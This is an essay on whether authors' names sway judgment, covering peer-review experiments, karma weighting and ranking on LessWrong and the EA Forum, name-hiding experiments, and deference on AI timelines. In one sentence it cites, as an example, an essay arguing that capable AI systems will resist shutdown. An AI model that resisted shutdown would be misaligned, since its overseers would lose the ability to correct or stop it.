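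Before the decision to publish, an individual proposal came up on 1.4 mailing lists on average. Having a chair among the authors added about 0.7 lists, and hiding the chair's name cut that increase by about 0.5 lists. Proposals from chairs also went through about 0.7 more rounds of revision, and nearly all of that difference disappeared when the name was hidden. The number of replies also fell when the name was hidden, but that could have been chance.

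These figures fit the idea that early discussion helps authors improve a draft, but they don't fully separate attention from judgment. An engineer may discuss a chair's proposal because they noticed it, or because the chair's name has already convinced them it's good.

Simcoe and Waguespack also found that hiding a chair's name made practically no difference to the working groups' own drafts, which people were going to read anyway. They take this as support for their explanation that names matter mainly when attention is scarce. But only about 54 of these drafts had a hidden chair, and the margin of error was about 16 percentage points either way, so the true effect could be as large as the 6.6 points they found for individual proposals. This makes the result weak evidence that names stop mattering once people read carefully. The finance reviewers had all agreed to read the paper and write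 a report on it, and the name still affected them a great deal.

### Is it reasonable to use the name?

Merton's work also contains a defence of using authors' names. *Factors affecting time to publication in information science* summarises it as the argument that a journal can more easily accept an eminent scientist's next paper because other people have already judged their past work. A reviewer can't repeat every calculation or check that the data are genuine, and a good record is some reassurance about both. Tomkins and colleagues accept that reviewers who know the authors' names may make better judgments overall.

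The finance experiment shows that reviewers used the name, but it used a single paper, so it can't show whether laureates' papers are usually better. Its ratings are still a problem for the defence, because an author's record may justify trusting the data but is a poor reason to think better of a table the reviewer can see. The conference experiment did not follow its papers after the reviews, so it can't test whether seeing names helped reviewers pick better ones.

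Simcoe and Waguespack have some evidence for the defence, and they tentatively conclude that the names conveyed real information about quality. When they considered chairmanship and past publications together, hiding the name of an author with many past publications still reduced the chance of publication, but hiding a chair's name no longer made a clear difference. Engineers may therefore have been responding more to an author's record than to the title of chair. Simcoe and Waguespack also used a test proposed by the economist Gary Becker. If chairs had an easier path to publication, some of their weaker proposals would get through, and their published work should earn fewer citations. Patent citations showed no clear difference, which suggests that chairs had no easier path. However, citations in academic articles gave a mixed result, and a few outstanding proposals by chairs could mask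 many mediocre ones.

*Blinded versus Unblinded Review* describes a more direct test, on 530 submissions to an academic conference. Reviewers who saw names predicted whether a submission would eventually be published about as well as reviewers who didn't, and neither group predicted the quality of the talks. If an author's record contained useful information that the paper didn't, the reviewers who saw names should have predicted better. Journals may also favour well-known authors, which should have given these reviewers a further advantage at predicting publication. The study concludes that names improve reviews too little to justify the risk of unfairness.

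Even if an author's record is informative, the reviewer may be the wrong person to use it. An editor can look up the record in a few minutes, but needs the reviewer for an independent impression, meaning what a specialist would believe from examining the reasons alone. If the reviewer and then the editor both adjust for the author's reputation, it is counted twice.

Lack of time is a better reason to choose what to read by author than to judge a paper by its author after reading it. Someone facing 1,800 pages a week has to ignore most of them, and choosing authors whose earlier work was good is better than choosing at random. A reviewer who has spent a day on one paper needs that shortcut much less.

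### What hiding names changes

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (2017), a longer account of the conference experiment, describes one of the best-known studies of names in peer review. The psychologists Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published papers, under invented names and institutions, to the journals that had printed them. Editors or reviewers recognised three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often because of what reviewers called serious flaws in the methods. The study is hard to interpret because Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any papers under the original names, and some of those would probably have failed too. When the machine-learning conference NIPS, now called NeurIPS, sent some submissions through two separate committees, the results implied that a repeat of the process would accept only 38% to 64% of the same papers.

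Showing reviewers the authors' names can change their judgments, but it doesn't always favour the most prestigious authors. The economist Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 submissions to the *American Economic Review* to single-blind or double-blind review. Authors from the most and least prestigious institutions did about equally well under both systems, while authors from the middle did better when reviewers could see who they were. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?*, which covers 21,535 articles from 71 computer-science conferences, found fewer contributions from newcomers at the conferences that showed reviewers the names, though other differences between the conferences might explain this. The British Ecological Society's three-year randomised trial found that hiding names reduced bias, according to *Double-anonymous peer review reduces reviewer bias, finds a three-year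 trial*.

Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) reports that ratings of the same paper varied more when reviewers didn't know who the authors were, and that prestige bias fell less than one would hope. The greater variation doesn't necessarily mean worse judgment. Two reviewers who both recognise a famous name may give similar scores because of the name, and their agreement then adds little evidence about the paper.

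Hiding names is also difficult. Machine-learning conferences often use double-blind review, but authors can post their papers online under their own names first. NIPS allowed this in 2016 and asked reviewers not to look for those papers. Researchers have also built software that identifies who wrote an anonymous paper 40% to 50% of the time, and about 80% of the time for authors with at least 100 earlier papers. Human reviewers often guess wrong. If anonymity is voluntary, authors who benefit most from their names can leave them visible. *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* examines 156,015 submissions to physics journals whose publisher encouraged anonymity, and finds that first authors with more citations were less likely to hide their names.

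These experiments all tested human reviewers, so they give no reason to assume that a language model would ignore a famous name on a paper it was reviewing.

### How forum essays differ from refereed papers

Forum readers usually see an alignment essay before anyone has refereed it, with the author's name at the top. They don't have to finish it or explain why they dislike it. A referee has to read the whole paper, answer set questions and defend a recommendation to an editor. These obligations did not stop the finance reviewers from favouring Smith, so forum readers, who don't have them, are unlikely to be less influenced by an author's name.

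Of these cases, the Internet Engineering Task Force is the most like a forum. Anyone could post a draft, discussion was public, and a proposal that nobody took up expired after six months. But engineers could eventually build a protocol and see whether it worked, and the finance reviewers at least had data and tables to check. An essay arguing that capable AI systems will resist shutdown may allow neither kind of check.

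A referee also normally writes a report alone, whereas a forum reader can see public objections that might correct a generous first reading. None of the peer-review experiments included anything like those objections.

The difference in reputation between Smith and Inoua is perhaps comparable to that between Bostrom and someone posting for the first time. Most alignment authors are in between, so for them the smaller effects at the computer-science conference are probably a better guide.

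The reviewers who agreed to review the paper knowing it was Inoua's treated it more leniently, and something similar probably happens on the forums. People choose to open an essay by a stranger, perhaps because the title interests them or because they like to give newcomers a chance. The few who read it may therefore judge it quite generously.

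## Do votes on alignment forums follow the author or the post?

Karma is the closest thing the alignment forums have to a referee's decision. Readers can see the author's name when they vote on a post, and the total helps determine how many other people see it. An author's reputation can affect that total if voters favour authors they recognise. Voters' own reputations also matter, because votes from people with more karma count for more. The forums' rules are public, but the best experiments on how names affect votes took place on other websites, so their results apply to alignment only by analogy.

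### What a vote is worth

On LessWrong, a click casts a normal vote, and clicking and holding casts a strong vote, which counts for more points the more karma the voter has. A help page by jimrandomh and others gives the full scale. These are some of its steps:

| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 point | 1 point |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
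| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

A normal vote is worth at most two points, so the big differences come from strong votes. Strong votes gain weight more slowly as karma rises. A voter whose strong vote is worth 6 points needs ten times as much karma to reach 9, and fifty times that to reach 16.

Suppose 25 newcomers with almost no karma upvote a post, and three established users with 25,000 karma each strongly downvote it. The newcomers add 25 points, and strong votes wouldn't have added more, because theirs are also worth one point. The established users' strong votes are worth 10 points each, so they subtract 30. The post ends up at −5, although 25 of its 28 voters upvoted it. A LessWrong developer mentioned in a comment on TurnTrout's post *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment* that a score of −5 hides a post by default even from the list of all posts. If the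 three established users had cast normal downvotes, the score would have been 19.

A vote's weight depends on the voter's karma, not the author's. Weighted voting therefore helps a famous author only if the users whose votes carry more weight like that author's posts more than other readers do. The weights alone don't show that they do, though it is plausible on a forum where established users have been reading each other for years.

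### From karma to readers

LessWrong ranks recent posts on its front page with a formula that it took from the technology site Hacker News:

score = karma / (age + b)^a

The constants a and b control how fast a post sinks as it ages. According to *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW*, by the site's team, readers can raise or lower the karma of posts on particular topics for their own front page. By default, the site boosts posts about rationality and how the world works. The team introduced that boost when posts about AI seemed likely to crowd out everything else.

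With invented values of a = 1.5 and b = 2 hours, a two-hour-old post with 5 karma has a score of 5/8, or about 0.6. One strong vote worth 10 points triples that to about 1.9. If the post gets no more votes, it will be more than six hours old before its score falls back to 0.6. During those four extra hours, it ranks higher on the front page than it would have without the vote, so more people can read it and vote. Authors with a following probably get their first votes sooner, so the formula can turn a small early advantage into a larger one.

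LessWrong's team later filled half of the default list for logged-in users with recommendations from an outside company's software, which learned from what people clicked, read and voted on. In early tests the software increased clicks by 20% to 30%, but mainly by showing people posts with provocative titles. The team then required half of the recommended posts to be more than a year old, and accepted a lower click rate. Votes did little to help fix the problem, because few readers voted and those who did readily voted for the provocative posts. The team knows little about how the software chooses posts, so it would be hard to find out how much the recommendations reflect readers' loyalty to particular authors.

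Moderators can also curate a post, which gives it a prominent place on the front page and sends it to subscribers by email. In LessWrong's early days, the editors who promoted posts included Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Moderators can see the author's name when they decide what to curate, and choosing a post may bring it more readers than many ordinary votes would.

### Voting again a year later

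LessWrong compares its annual review to peer review. Each winter, users vote again on posts from the previous year, after the initial excitement has passed and mistakes have had time to surface. *Are we full of bullshit?*, the team's announcement of the review of 2024 posts, argues that the forum needs the review because most of its subjects don't allow quick, decisive experiments.

Users first cast preliminary votes, and a post with at least two positive votes enters a month of discussion. If somebody then reviews it, it goes on to a final vote. Each voter has 500 points, and stronger votes use disproportionately more of them. A vote of strength 1 uses 1 point, a vote of strength 4 uses 10, and a vote of strength 9, the maximum, uses 45. Someone could give the maximum to eleven posts, or a 4 to fifty. This scale discourages people from giving the maximum to everything by an author they like.

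Out of 4,826 posts written in 2024, users nominated 671, and 196 of those received a review and a positive vote total. The top 50 entered the site's "Best of LessWrong" collection, according to *Voting results for the 2024 Review*. Only 363 people voted, and the site multiplied each vote by the voter's strong-vote power, so a 9 from someone with 10,000 karma counted for 81 and a 9 from someone with 100 karma counted for 27.

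The review can correct for haste and fashion, but it isn't designed to correct for reputation. Voters can see who wrote each post, and established users have even more influence in the review than in everyday voting, because their strong-vote power applies to every vote. One user complained that only very active readers have read enough posts to spend all their points. Another noticed that writing the first review of a weak post helps it qualify for the final vote, so critics may do better not to review it. The site attaches a critical review to a winning post if the review gets at least 10 karma.

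The announced plan was to report results separately for all voters and for those with more than 1,000 karma. A difference between the two lists would show that established users have different preferences, but not whether they know more or are more attached to familiar authors.

### The argument over weighted votes

The EA Forum took its weighted votes from LessWrong. On 28 April 2025, Howard (2025) asked the forum's users in *Poll* whether people with more karma should have more powerful votes. His own strong vote was worth 6 points, compared with 2 for someone with 10 to 100 karma. He worried that people with the dominant opinions would earn more karma, and so gain more power to reward those opinions. *Revisiting the karma system* argues that posts repeating the group's beliefs would get plenty of attention even with equal votes, because the users with the most karma are usually the most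 active and committed members.

Defenders of the system replied that karma is a rough but useful measure of judgment. They argued that someone who has written many useful posts can probably recognise someone else's, while a new account may belong to a troll or to a person voting twice. Toby Tremlett thought that weighted votes made the forum easier to moderate, and said he usually agreed with the negative scores he saw on posts. The user titotal answered that volunteers manage a much busier forum about Excel. In titotal's view, people get high karma by commenting a lot in a tone that the forum's users already like.

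Another user, Knight Lee, gave an example of how the feedback might work, with two factions of 67 and 33 people that each upvote only their own members. With equal votes, the larger faction's comments would score about twice as high. If voting power were proportional to karma, its members would soon each have twice the power of the smaller faction's members, so their comments would score four times as high, then eight times, and so on.

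Knight Lee acknowledged that the real scale is much flatter than this. On LessWrong's scale, if the members of the larger faction had 10,000 karma each and the others had 5,000, their strong votes would be worth 9 and 8 points respectively. The larger faction's advantage would grow only from about 2.0 to about 2.3. The feedback is therefore weak among established users. The scale makes a much bigger difference between established users and newcomers, whose strong votes are worth only a point or two.

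A commenter called Jason was more concerned about how often people cast strong votes. He described a comment with nine normal upvotes worth 2 points each and three strong downvotes worth 9, 8 and 7, which give it a score of −6. The nine upvoters could have cast strong votes too, but they had no way of knowing they needed to. Jason suggested counting at most a third of the votes on either side as strong when deciding whether to hide something. *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum* favors abolishing strong votes, or at least halving them.

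Under the EA Forum's guidelines, people should judge each post on its merits, and liking the author is one example of a bad reason to upvote. Administrators can do little to enforce this because votes are private unless administrators suspect abuse, such as mass downvoting. Bob Jacobs said that when he argued against a controversial view, people also downvoted his earlier writing, and he lost voting power as a result. If his account is right, those votes were a response to the author, and the voting system gave his opponents a reason to cast them.

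Abraham Rowe had sometimes posted unpopular opinions, and still saw controversial posts change people's minds. He thought that if weighted votes were entrenching established users, there would be more evidence of it by now. But Jacobs pointed out that people who dislike the system tend to leave, so a poll of those who remain will make it look better than it is. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda argued that equal votes would help only if there were valuable posts with low karma that would have high karma under a more democratic system, and he doubted that there were many.

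The forums could test Nanda's claim with data they already have. *Possible changes to EA a big upvoted list* includes a proposal to let each reader choose a "Democratic Karma" setting, in which all votes have equal weight. Recalculating old scores with equal weights would show which posts rise or fall, but it would miss the votes that people never cast because a post had already dropped out of sight. It also would not reveal bias towards famous authors if newcomers and established users share it.

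### Hiding names at random

In *Identity effects in social media*, Taylor, Muchnik and colleagues (2023) tested whether voters respond to commenters' names by running an 89-week experiment on a social news site similar to Reddit. Each time a user viewed a comment, the site had a 5% chance of hiding the commenter's username. The experiment covered 346,559 comments by 3,725 people, with 11.9 million views that showed the name and 632,000 that didn't.

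On average, showing the name increased the chance of an upvote by 0.196 percentage points per view. A typical comment received 1.54 upvotes from 36 views, or about 4.3 per 100 views, so this was an increase of about 5%, or roughly one extra upvote for every 14 comments. Replies increased by about 7%, and downvotes did not clearly change.

The average effect was small, but names had larger effects for some commenters, helping some and hurting others. Taylor (2014), in *New Working Paper*, had already reported effects in both directions in a summary of an earlier version. The experiment had enough data to examine 149 of the most active commenters separately. For 28 of them, the name made a statistically significant difference to upvotes, compared with the seven or eight expected by chance alone. The experiment detected no effect for the other 121, though it could have missed small ones.

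Taylor and colleagues then looked at what the names conveyed. They measured a commenter's reputation by the average score of their comments over the previous three days. Showing the name helped people with high recent scores more than people with low ones. The largest effect came from the commenter's relationship with the viewer. If a commenter had upvoted everything the viewer had written in the previous three days, showing the name raised the chance that the viewer would upvote the commenter in return by about another 2.5 percentage points. Only 8% of pairs had voted on each other recently, but that proportion could be much higher on a small forum where the same people meet every week.

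People were also about 0.2 percentage points more likely to vote within seven seconds when they could see the author's name, which fits the idea that they were using it as a shortcut. The difference is small and comes only from views that ended in a vote, and readers may have voted on different kinds of comments when the names were missing.

### What "28% to 61%" means

In the experiment's best-known result, names accounted for 28% to 61% of certain variation in voting. MIT Sloan (2022) described this in a press release as "over half of the variance in users' decisions" to vote up or down, but the calculation behind the figures doesn't support that description.

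The statistical model for a view of a comment is roughly

chance of a vote = βX + δD + γDX + baselines for the viewer and the commenter.

Here X is the commenter's reputation, and D is 1 if the name is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The coefficient β measures how strongly votes follow reputation when the name is hidden, and the interaction coefficient γ measures how much stronger that relationship becomes when the name is visible. The published percentage is |γ| / (|γ| + |β|).

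| Effect of one extra point of reputation | Name hidden (β) | Added when name is visible (γ) | γ as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an upvote (percentage points) | +0.424 | +0.163 | 28% |
| Chance of a downvote (percentage points) | −0.129 | −0.199 | 61% |

Comments by people with better recent scores got more upvotes even when names were hidden. The gap was 0.424 points with names hidden, and showing them widened it by 0.163 points, so the name accounted for 28% of the relationship between reputation and upvotes (0.163 / (0.163 + 0.424)). The name mattered more for downvotes, where showing it more than doubled the protection that a good reputation gave.

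The 28% and 61% cover only the part of voting that is related to a commenter's recent scores, and most differences between votes are unrelated to those scores. The full model, including the baselines for every viewer and commenter, explained only about 7% of the variation in upvotes and 4% of the variation in downvotes, so names can't have explained more than half of people's decisions. Because of the baselines, β also omits any steady advantage that a consistently good commenter has over a consistently bad one. It reflects only the votes associated with a commenter doing better or worse than usual, so the name's share looks larger than it would if the calculation included permanent differences in quality.

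One published percentage, the 38% attributed to showing names, is hard to interpret. When names were hidden, people who had commented a lot in the previous three days got fewer upvotes per view (β = −0.207), and showing their names reduced that disadvantage (γ = +0.127). The 38% comes from ignoring the signs and dividing 0.127 by the sum of the two numbers. But showing names reduced the disadvantage, so it can't be responsible for 38% of it.

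Chand, Weiß and Gutzeit (2024), in *A Comment on Identity Effects in Social Media*, ran the original code on the original data and reported a range of 15% to 60%. The 15% is for replies, while the original range covers only votes, so the lower figure does not show that the effect shrank. Their range for votes is 26% to 60%, almost the same as the original. They also tried a different type of statistical model and got broadly similar results. They mostly criticized how the original results were reported, such as the use of p < 0.1 as the threshold for significance instead of the usual 0.05.

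There is thus good evidence that a familiar name changes some votes, and that much of the advantage of well-regarded commenters does not depend on readers seeing their names. The effect of names could be larger or smaller on an alignment forum. The news site used pseudonyms and showed comments in chronological order, whereas LessWrong readers may know an author's job and books, and karma there affects what people see next. A long essay gives voters more to judge than a short comment does, but the finance reviewers had a whole paper and still favoured Vernon Smith.

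### Planted votes and planted comments

If early votes influence later ones, a small advantage from a name could grow even among readers who don't care who the author is. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013), another experiment on a social news site, tested the effect of early votes by randomly giving some comments a single artificial vote. An artificial upvote made people 32% more likely to rate the comment positively and raised its final score by 25% on average. Artificial downvotes had no such lasting effect because other users corrected them.

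Some of the increase came from changed opinions and some from people who would not otherwise have voted. The effect varied with the topic and with whether the earlier opinion came from a friend or an enemy. The site didn't make highly rated comments more visible, as TurnTrout notes, so the same vote might have a larger effect on a forum that ranks posts by karma. A first vote on LessWrong can also be worth up to 16 points.

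The writer gwern tried something similar on LessWrong in 2012 (*LW anchoring experiment*), after another user noticed that many high-scoring posts had a first comment beginning with "upvoted". After publishing a post, gwern used a second account to comment that he had either upvoted or downvoted it, depending on a coin flip, and gave a vague reason such as "not enough math". He did not actually vote. He also invited other frequent authors to do the same with their posts, and recorded each post's karma a month later.

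The trial ended with 17 posts. The eight with a positive first comment averaged 44 karma, and the nine with a negative one averaged about 21. But one of the eight, a post by Scott Alexander, had 120 karma. Without it, the positive group's average falls to 33, and the gap shrinks by almost half. A test that doesn't assume a particular distribution of scores gave p = 0.11 with Alexander's post and p = 0.20 without it, so the difference could easily be chance. Another of gwern's analyses found a clear effect, but it assumed that karma varies much less from post to post than it does.

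Gwern's result therefore neither confirms nor rules out an effect as large as the one on the news site. The clearest difference was in the karma of the planted comments, which averaged about −6 for empty criticism and stayed close to zero for empty praise.

Both experiments test whether a post's early reception affects its final score. Neither varied the author's name, so they bear on reputation only if famous authors get a better early reception. Alexander's post also shows how easily a single post can change the result of a small trial on these forums. If the coin flip had put it in the other group and it had still reached 120 karma, the averages would have been almost equal, about 33 for the positive group and 31 for the negative one.

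### Reading without names

LessWrong readers who don't want to see names or scores can hide them with a tool that users call an anti-kibitzer, because to kibitz is to offer unwanted comments from the sidelines. The user who wrote the first one in the site's early days later made *LessWrong v2.0 Anti-Kibitzer (hides comment authors and vote counts)* for the redesigned site. It replaces each name with a coloured bar, so readers can still tell when the same person comments twice in a conversation. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the same posts, has a similar button, and LessWrong has a setting that hides usernames until the reader hovers over them.

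These tools hide names and scores imperfectly. When the new version came out, a user reported that both appeared on the home page for about three seconds before vanishing. Comments also stayed sorted by karma unless the reader changed the setting, so readers could still tell which ones were popular.

After using the original tool briefly, its author found that he had mistaken several people's comments for Yudkowsky's and had been too quick to dismiss as trolls some people whose comments contained good arguments. Another user hid the names after joining LessWrong, soon lost much of the motivation to read anything, and switched back about a week later. That user thought the loss of motivation was probably a bad sign about their reasons for reading. A third person, commenting on *[Meta] anonymous merit or public status*, turns the tool on only when they have time to read a lot of posts. These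 reports suggest that names affect what people choose to read as well as what they think of it, but the reports come from a few people who were already worried about bias.

LessWrong displays a comment's author, karma and agreement score before its text. TurnTrout argued that this makes it harder for readers to form their own opinion, and suggested changing the default for everyone by moving the information below the text and hiding the scores for the first hour. Habryka, who runs the site, replied that he reads perhaps 10% of what he scrolls past and needs some indication of quality before he decides what to read.

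The objection is stronger for names than for scores. Another commenter called the username perhaps the most important sign of quality, and said a comment means something different when it comes from the post's author. Someone else argued that it is rational to give more credence to a person with an accurate record. The answer was that readers who vote based on other people's approval add nothing of their own and may start an information cascade, in which people copy earlier judgments. One suggestion was to let people vote only if they had not seen the score, and another was to give extra weight to votes cast without seeing it.

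Hiding scores would also prevent some useful corrections. One of the developers sometimes strongly upvotes a reasonable post that early downvotes have pushed below zero, then withdraws his vote once other people's votes have raised the score. He can do this only if he can see the score. When someone proposed testing the new layout on a random group of users, he answered that he had spent hundreds of hours on such tests and rarely learned anything useful.

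Taylor and colleagues' research suggests a less disruptive method, in which a site could hide names in a small random fraction of views and use the votes from those views to rank content for everyone. In their simulation, this was about as good as ordinary votes at finding comments that people would upvote, and better at avoiding comments that people would downvote. But they judged success by how people voted when names were hidden, which somewhat favoured rankings based on the same kind of vote. The simulation also doesn't show that the chosen comments had better arguments.

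### Karma by author

*History of LessWrong some data graphics* charts the hundred authors with the most posts and those whose posts generated the most discussion. *New data visualisations of the EA Forum* adds up karma by the first author of each post. Neither separates the quality of a post from the name on it, and no public analysis of karma by author appears to do so.

Total scores are a particularly poor guide because they rise with the number of posts an author writes. Average scores can also mislead. As the EA Forum grew, posts could collect votes from more people, whose votes also carried more weight, so a recent post may have a higher score than an older one of the same quality. An author who became famous during those years would therefore seem to benefit from fame even if readers never looked at the name.

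Users who already hide names chose to do so and probably differ from other readers, so their votes may not be a good comparison. They are also so few that publishing their votes might reveal who cast them. Hiding names at random would solve the problem of self-selection, but it needs a lot of data. To estimate the effect of one person's name, Taylor and colleagues required at least 16,210 views of that person's comments, of which only about 800 would have had the name hidden. A famous alignment author might get that many views with a few posts, but someone who has posted twice probably would not. A forum would therefore have to combine data from many newcomers and estimate the average effect of being unknown.

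## Whom do people in alignment defer to, and when is that reasonable?

The simplest way to learn where people's beliefs come from is to ask them whose judgment they rely on. Votes are less direct evidence, because readers can upvote an essay without believing it. A few people in the field have asked, and their results concern alignment directly, unlike the experiments with finance papers and answering machines. But the samples are small, and people don't always know where their beliefs came from.

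### Whom forum users named in 2022

AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach some milestone, such as being able to do most human jobs. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, suspected that far more people quoted timelines than had examined the reasons for them and formed an independent impression. If so, people were treating each other's estimates as separate evidence when nearly all of them went back to the same ten or so people. The field could then become confident about a question that hardly anyone had studied. Clarke asked people who gave a date to say whom they were deferring to, and attached a short survey.

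In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong ranked the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines. Clarke and McCaffary (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, reported that the two most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as common as any other. The next most common were Daniel Kokotajlo (a forecaster who later worked on the scenario *AI 2027*), Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but left the same names at the top.

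The sources were less varied than the number of names suggests. Clarke and McCaffary put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's 2020 report in one cluster because they thought these views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. They put Yudkowsky in another cluster with MIRI, the research institute he helped found. Someone who named Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano may have felt that three people supported their view, when much of the support came from one line of reasoning.

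Anyone could take the survey, so we can't infer from it how common deference was among forum users, let alone professional researchers. A commenter who had expected fewer "myself" answers suggested that people with views of their own had more reason to respond, because it's cool to say you have them. The survey also had no question about how much weight people gave each name. Nobody has settled how much of an argument a person must examine before their view counts as an independent impression, so two people who had done the same reading might have answered differently.

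One respondent doubted their own answer. They couldn't remember whether they had claimed an independent view, but thought they might have. Looking back, they had been confused, had disagreed with other people's methods, and had picked up intuitions by spending time with a particular group. They had heard that Cotra said 2040 or 2050 and that Kokotajlo said five or seven years, and had given these numbers more weight than the methods behind them deserved. They realised that the people around them were deferring to the same few forecasters. If other respondents made the same mistake, some of the "myself" answers should be counted as deference to Cotra or Kokotajlo.

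People sometimes defer even when they have heard the reasons for a view. A commenter on Clarke's post described accepting a timeline because of the technical reasons given for it, when those reasons were really an excuse to trust the speaker. The speaker had also selected the reasons, and someone who expects AI soon may not mention the best arguments for expecting it late. Another person recalled reading Yudkowsky's Sequences in 2014 and 2015. The case that AI could be dangerous had made sense to them, but they had mostly deferred to Yudkowsky because they had noticed that he was much smarter than they were on these subjects.

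A third person remembered hearing from more than a dozen people in 2018 that AI was about to reach a certain capability. When asked why they believed this, they said smart people they trusted had told them. The claim traced back to Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, so their agreement added almost no evidence beyond his word. About a year later, he turned out to be right.

### Why ten people can agree on the evidence of two

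People can end up deferring to others without being lazy or conformist. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how this can happen when everyone reasons correctly.

Suppose researchers decide in turn whether to adopt an idea that is equally likely to be true or false. Each examines the idea privately and reaches the right conclusion two times in three. Each can see what earlier researchers decided, but not what they concluded privately.

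The first researcher follows her own conclusion. The second does the same if he agrees with her. If he disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we assume for now that he still follows his own conclusion. If both adopt the idea, the third researcher can therefore infer that both found in its favour. Each favourable conclusion doubles the odds that the idea is true, which makes them 4 to 1. If her own examination goes against the idea, the odds are still 2 to 1 in its favour, so she adopts it whatever she finds.

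The fourth researcher understands this, so he learns nothing from her decision. That leaves him in the same position she was in, and he adopts the idea too. Everyone after him does the same, which is called an information cascade.

| What a newcomer sees | Odds that the idea is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher's own conclusion | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Two independent conclusions that agree | 4 to 1 | 80% |
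| Ten people who agree in a cascade | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Ten independent conclusions that agree | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |

A newcomer who mistakes the third situation for the fourth will be almost certain of something that has a one in five chance of being false.

Course notes from Jackson State University (2015) work through a similar case with coloured balls in an urn, and put the chance of everyone being wrong at one in nine. That is only the chance that the first two people are both misled. If the first two disagree, the next pair starts afresh, and including the cases where a later pair is misled raises the chance of a wrong cascade to one in five. A researcher working alone would be wrong one time in three, so a queue of any length does only a little better than one person. If ten researchers decided independently and voted, settling ties with a coin, the vote would be wrong about 14% of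 the time. With a hundred, it would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

In the 1992 model, a person whose evidence is balanced flips a coin instead of following their own conclusion. The second adoption may have been a coin flip, so it is weaker evidence. When ten people in a cascade adopt an idea, the odds in its favor are only 5 to 2, lower than two independent conclusions would give, and the crowd is wrong two times in seven.

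Bikhchandani and colleagues stress that cascades are fragile. If two people published private conclusions against the idea, those would cancel the two conclusions that started the cascade, however many people had joined since. A single dissenting researcher known to be right nine times in ten could reverse it, because odds of 9 to 1 against the idea outweigh odds of 4 to 1 in favour. People in a field can therefore protect it from cascades by publishing what they privately concluded, even when they decide to go along with everyone else.

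The model is too pessimistic about alignment research, where people publish arguments and probabilities as well as decisions. Readers who see someone's reasons can judge those reasons for themselves. But the estimates that people repeat in conversation often come without reasons, as in Clarke's survey and the story about Hassabis, and the model fits those cases better.

### A survey of leaders in 2026

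A more recent survey raised a similar worry about people near the top of the field. The Summit on Existential Security is a small, invitation-only meeting for leaders in AI safety and in work on other threats to humanity's survival. Its organisers surveyed attendees in February 2026, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. On priorities, they agreed most clearly about the risk that people use AI to seize power, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. Forty-three of the 59 wanted the field to put more or much more effort into this risk.

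One critic argued that such agreement could arise because the organisers invite people who partly share a set of ideas, ask them to read memos by some of the most central figures behind those ideas, poll them, and then report that leaders agree. Several widely read memos had argued for this priority. The critic thought the people invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking about these risks.

One of the organisers replied that they had recommended particular memos only at first, and had soon switched to ranking memos by attendees' votes. Attendees voted heavily for memos on the misuse of AI by people in power. The organiser also thought many had probably answered the survey before reading any memos, but didn't have the full data. Without it, nobody can tell how many of the 43 already held this view. Next time, the organisers could ask the same questions before sending out the memos and again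 afterwards. The change in the answers would measure the memos' effect, but it would not separate the effect of good arguments from that of famous names unless some people received the memos unsigned.

### When a checked argument makes the author irrelevant

Some deference is reasonable despite the problems described so far, because nobody can check everything and an author with a good record is more likely to be right. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, held that an author's standing should hardly matter once a reader has seen the argument and can follow it completely.

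In his example, a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks. If neither gives reasons, it makes sense to believe the geologist and doubt the teenager. But if both then present full and equally good technical cases, with references that check out, a reader who understands them has little reason to prefer the geologist.

Yudkowsky explains this with a chain of causes. True claims tend to have good arguments, and good arguments tend to convince experts. An expert's belief is evidence because it suggests that a good argument exists. Once you have the argument, the expert's belief tells you nothing more:

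P(true | argument, expert's belief) = P(true | argument).

In statistical terms, the argument screens off the expert's belief, meaning that once you know the argument, the belief adds no further evidence. Similarly, knowing that it is night may suggest that the sprinkler is on and the pavement is slippery, but if you can already see the sprinkler running, knowing the time doesn't help you judge whether the pavement is slippery.

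As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 80% of a well-known alignment author's arguments are sound and 40% of an unknown author's are. A sound argument makes its conclusion 90% likely, and a flawed one leaves it at 50%. The argument in a given essay has two steps, and if it is flawed, the flaw is equally likely to be in either. One reader sees only the conclusion, another checks one step and finds it good, and a third does the same for both.

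| How much the reader has checked | Belief if the author is well known | Belief if the author is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82% | 66% |
| One step, which holds | 86% | 73% |
| Both steps, which hold | 90% | 90% |

Checking the whole argument removes the 16-point gap between the authors. Checking half of it removes only about 3 points, because the flaw may be in the other half, where the author's record is the reader's only guide. Even a reader who has understood most of an essay therefore has reason to consider who wrote it.

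Yudkowsky accepted that readers can never completely stop relying on authority. An expert is more likely to know about counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and judging how strong a step is can take decades of experience. He would still give slightly more credence to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself. In the comments, Robin Hanson objected that few authors give full technical cases to readers who can understand them, and that the published argument is often only a small part of what convinced its author. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought that people who can partly judge an argument usually rely too much on authority and would do better to give the argument more weight.

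Another commenter, writing 17 years later, thought that much of the public now makes the opposite mistake. Popular cranks can beat experts in debate because the audience wrongly believes it can follow the technical arguments, and someone who checks only part of an argument may miss the one flaw that ruins it.

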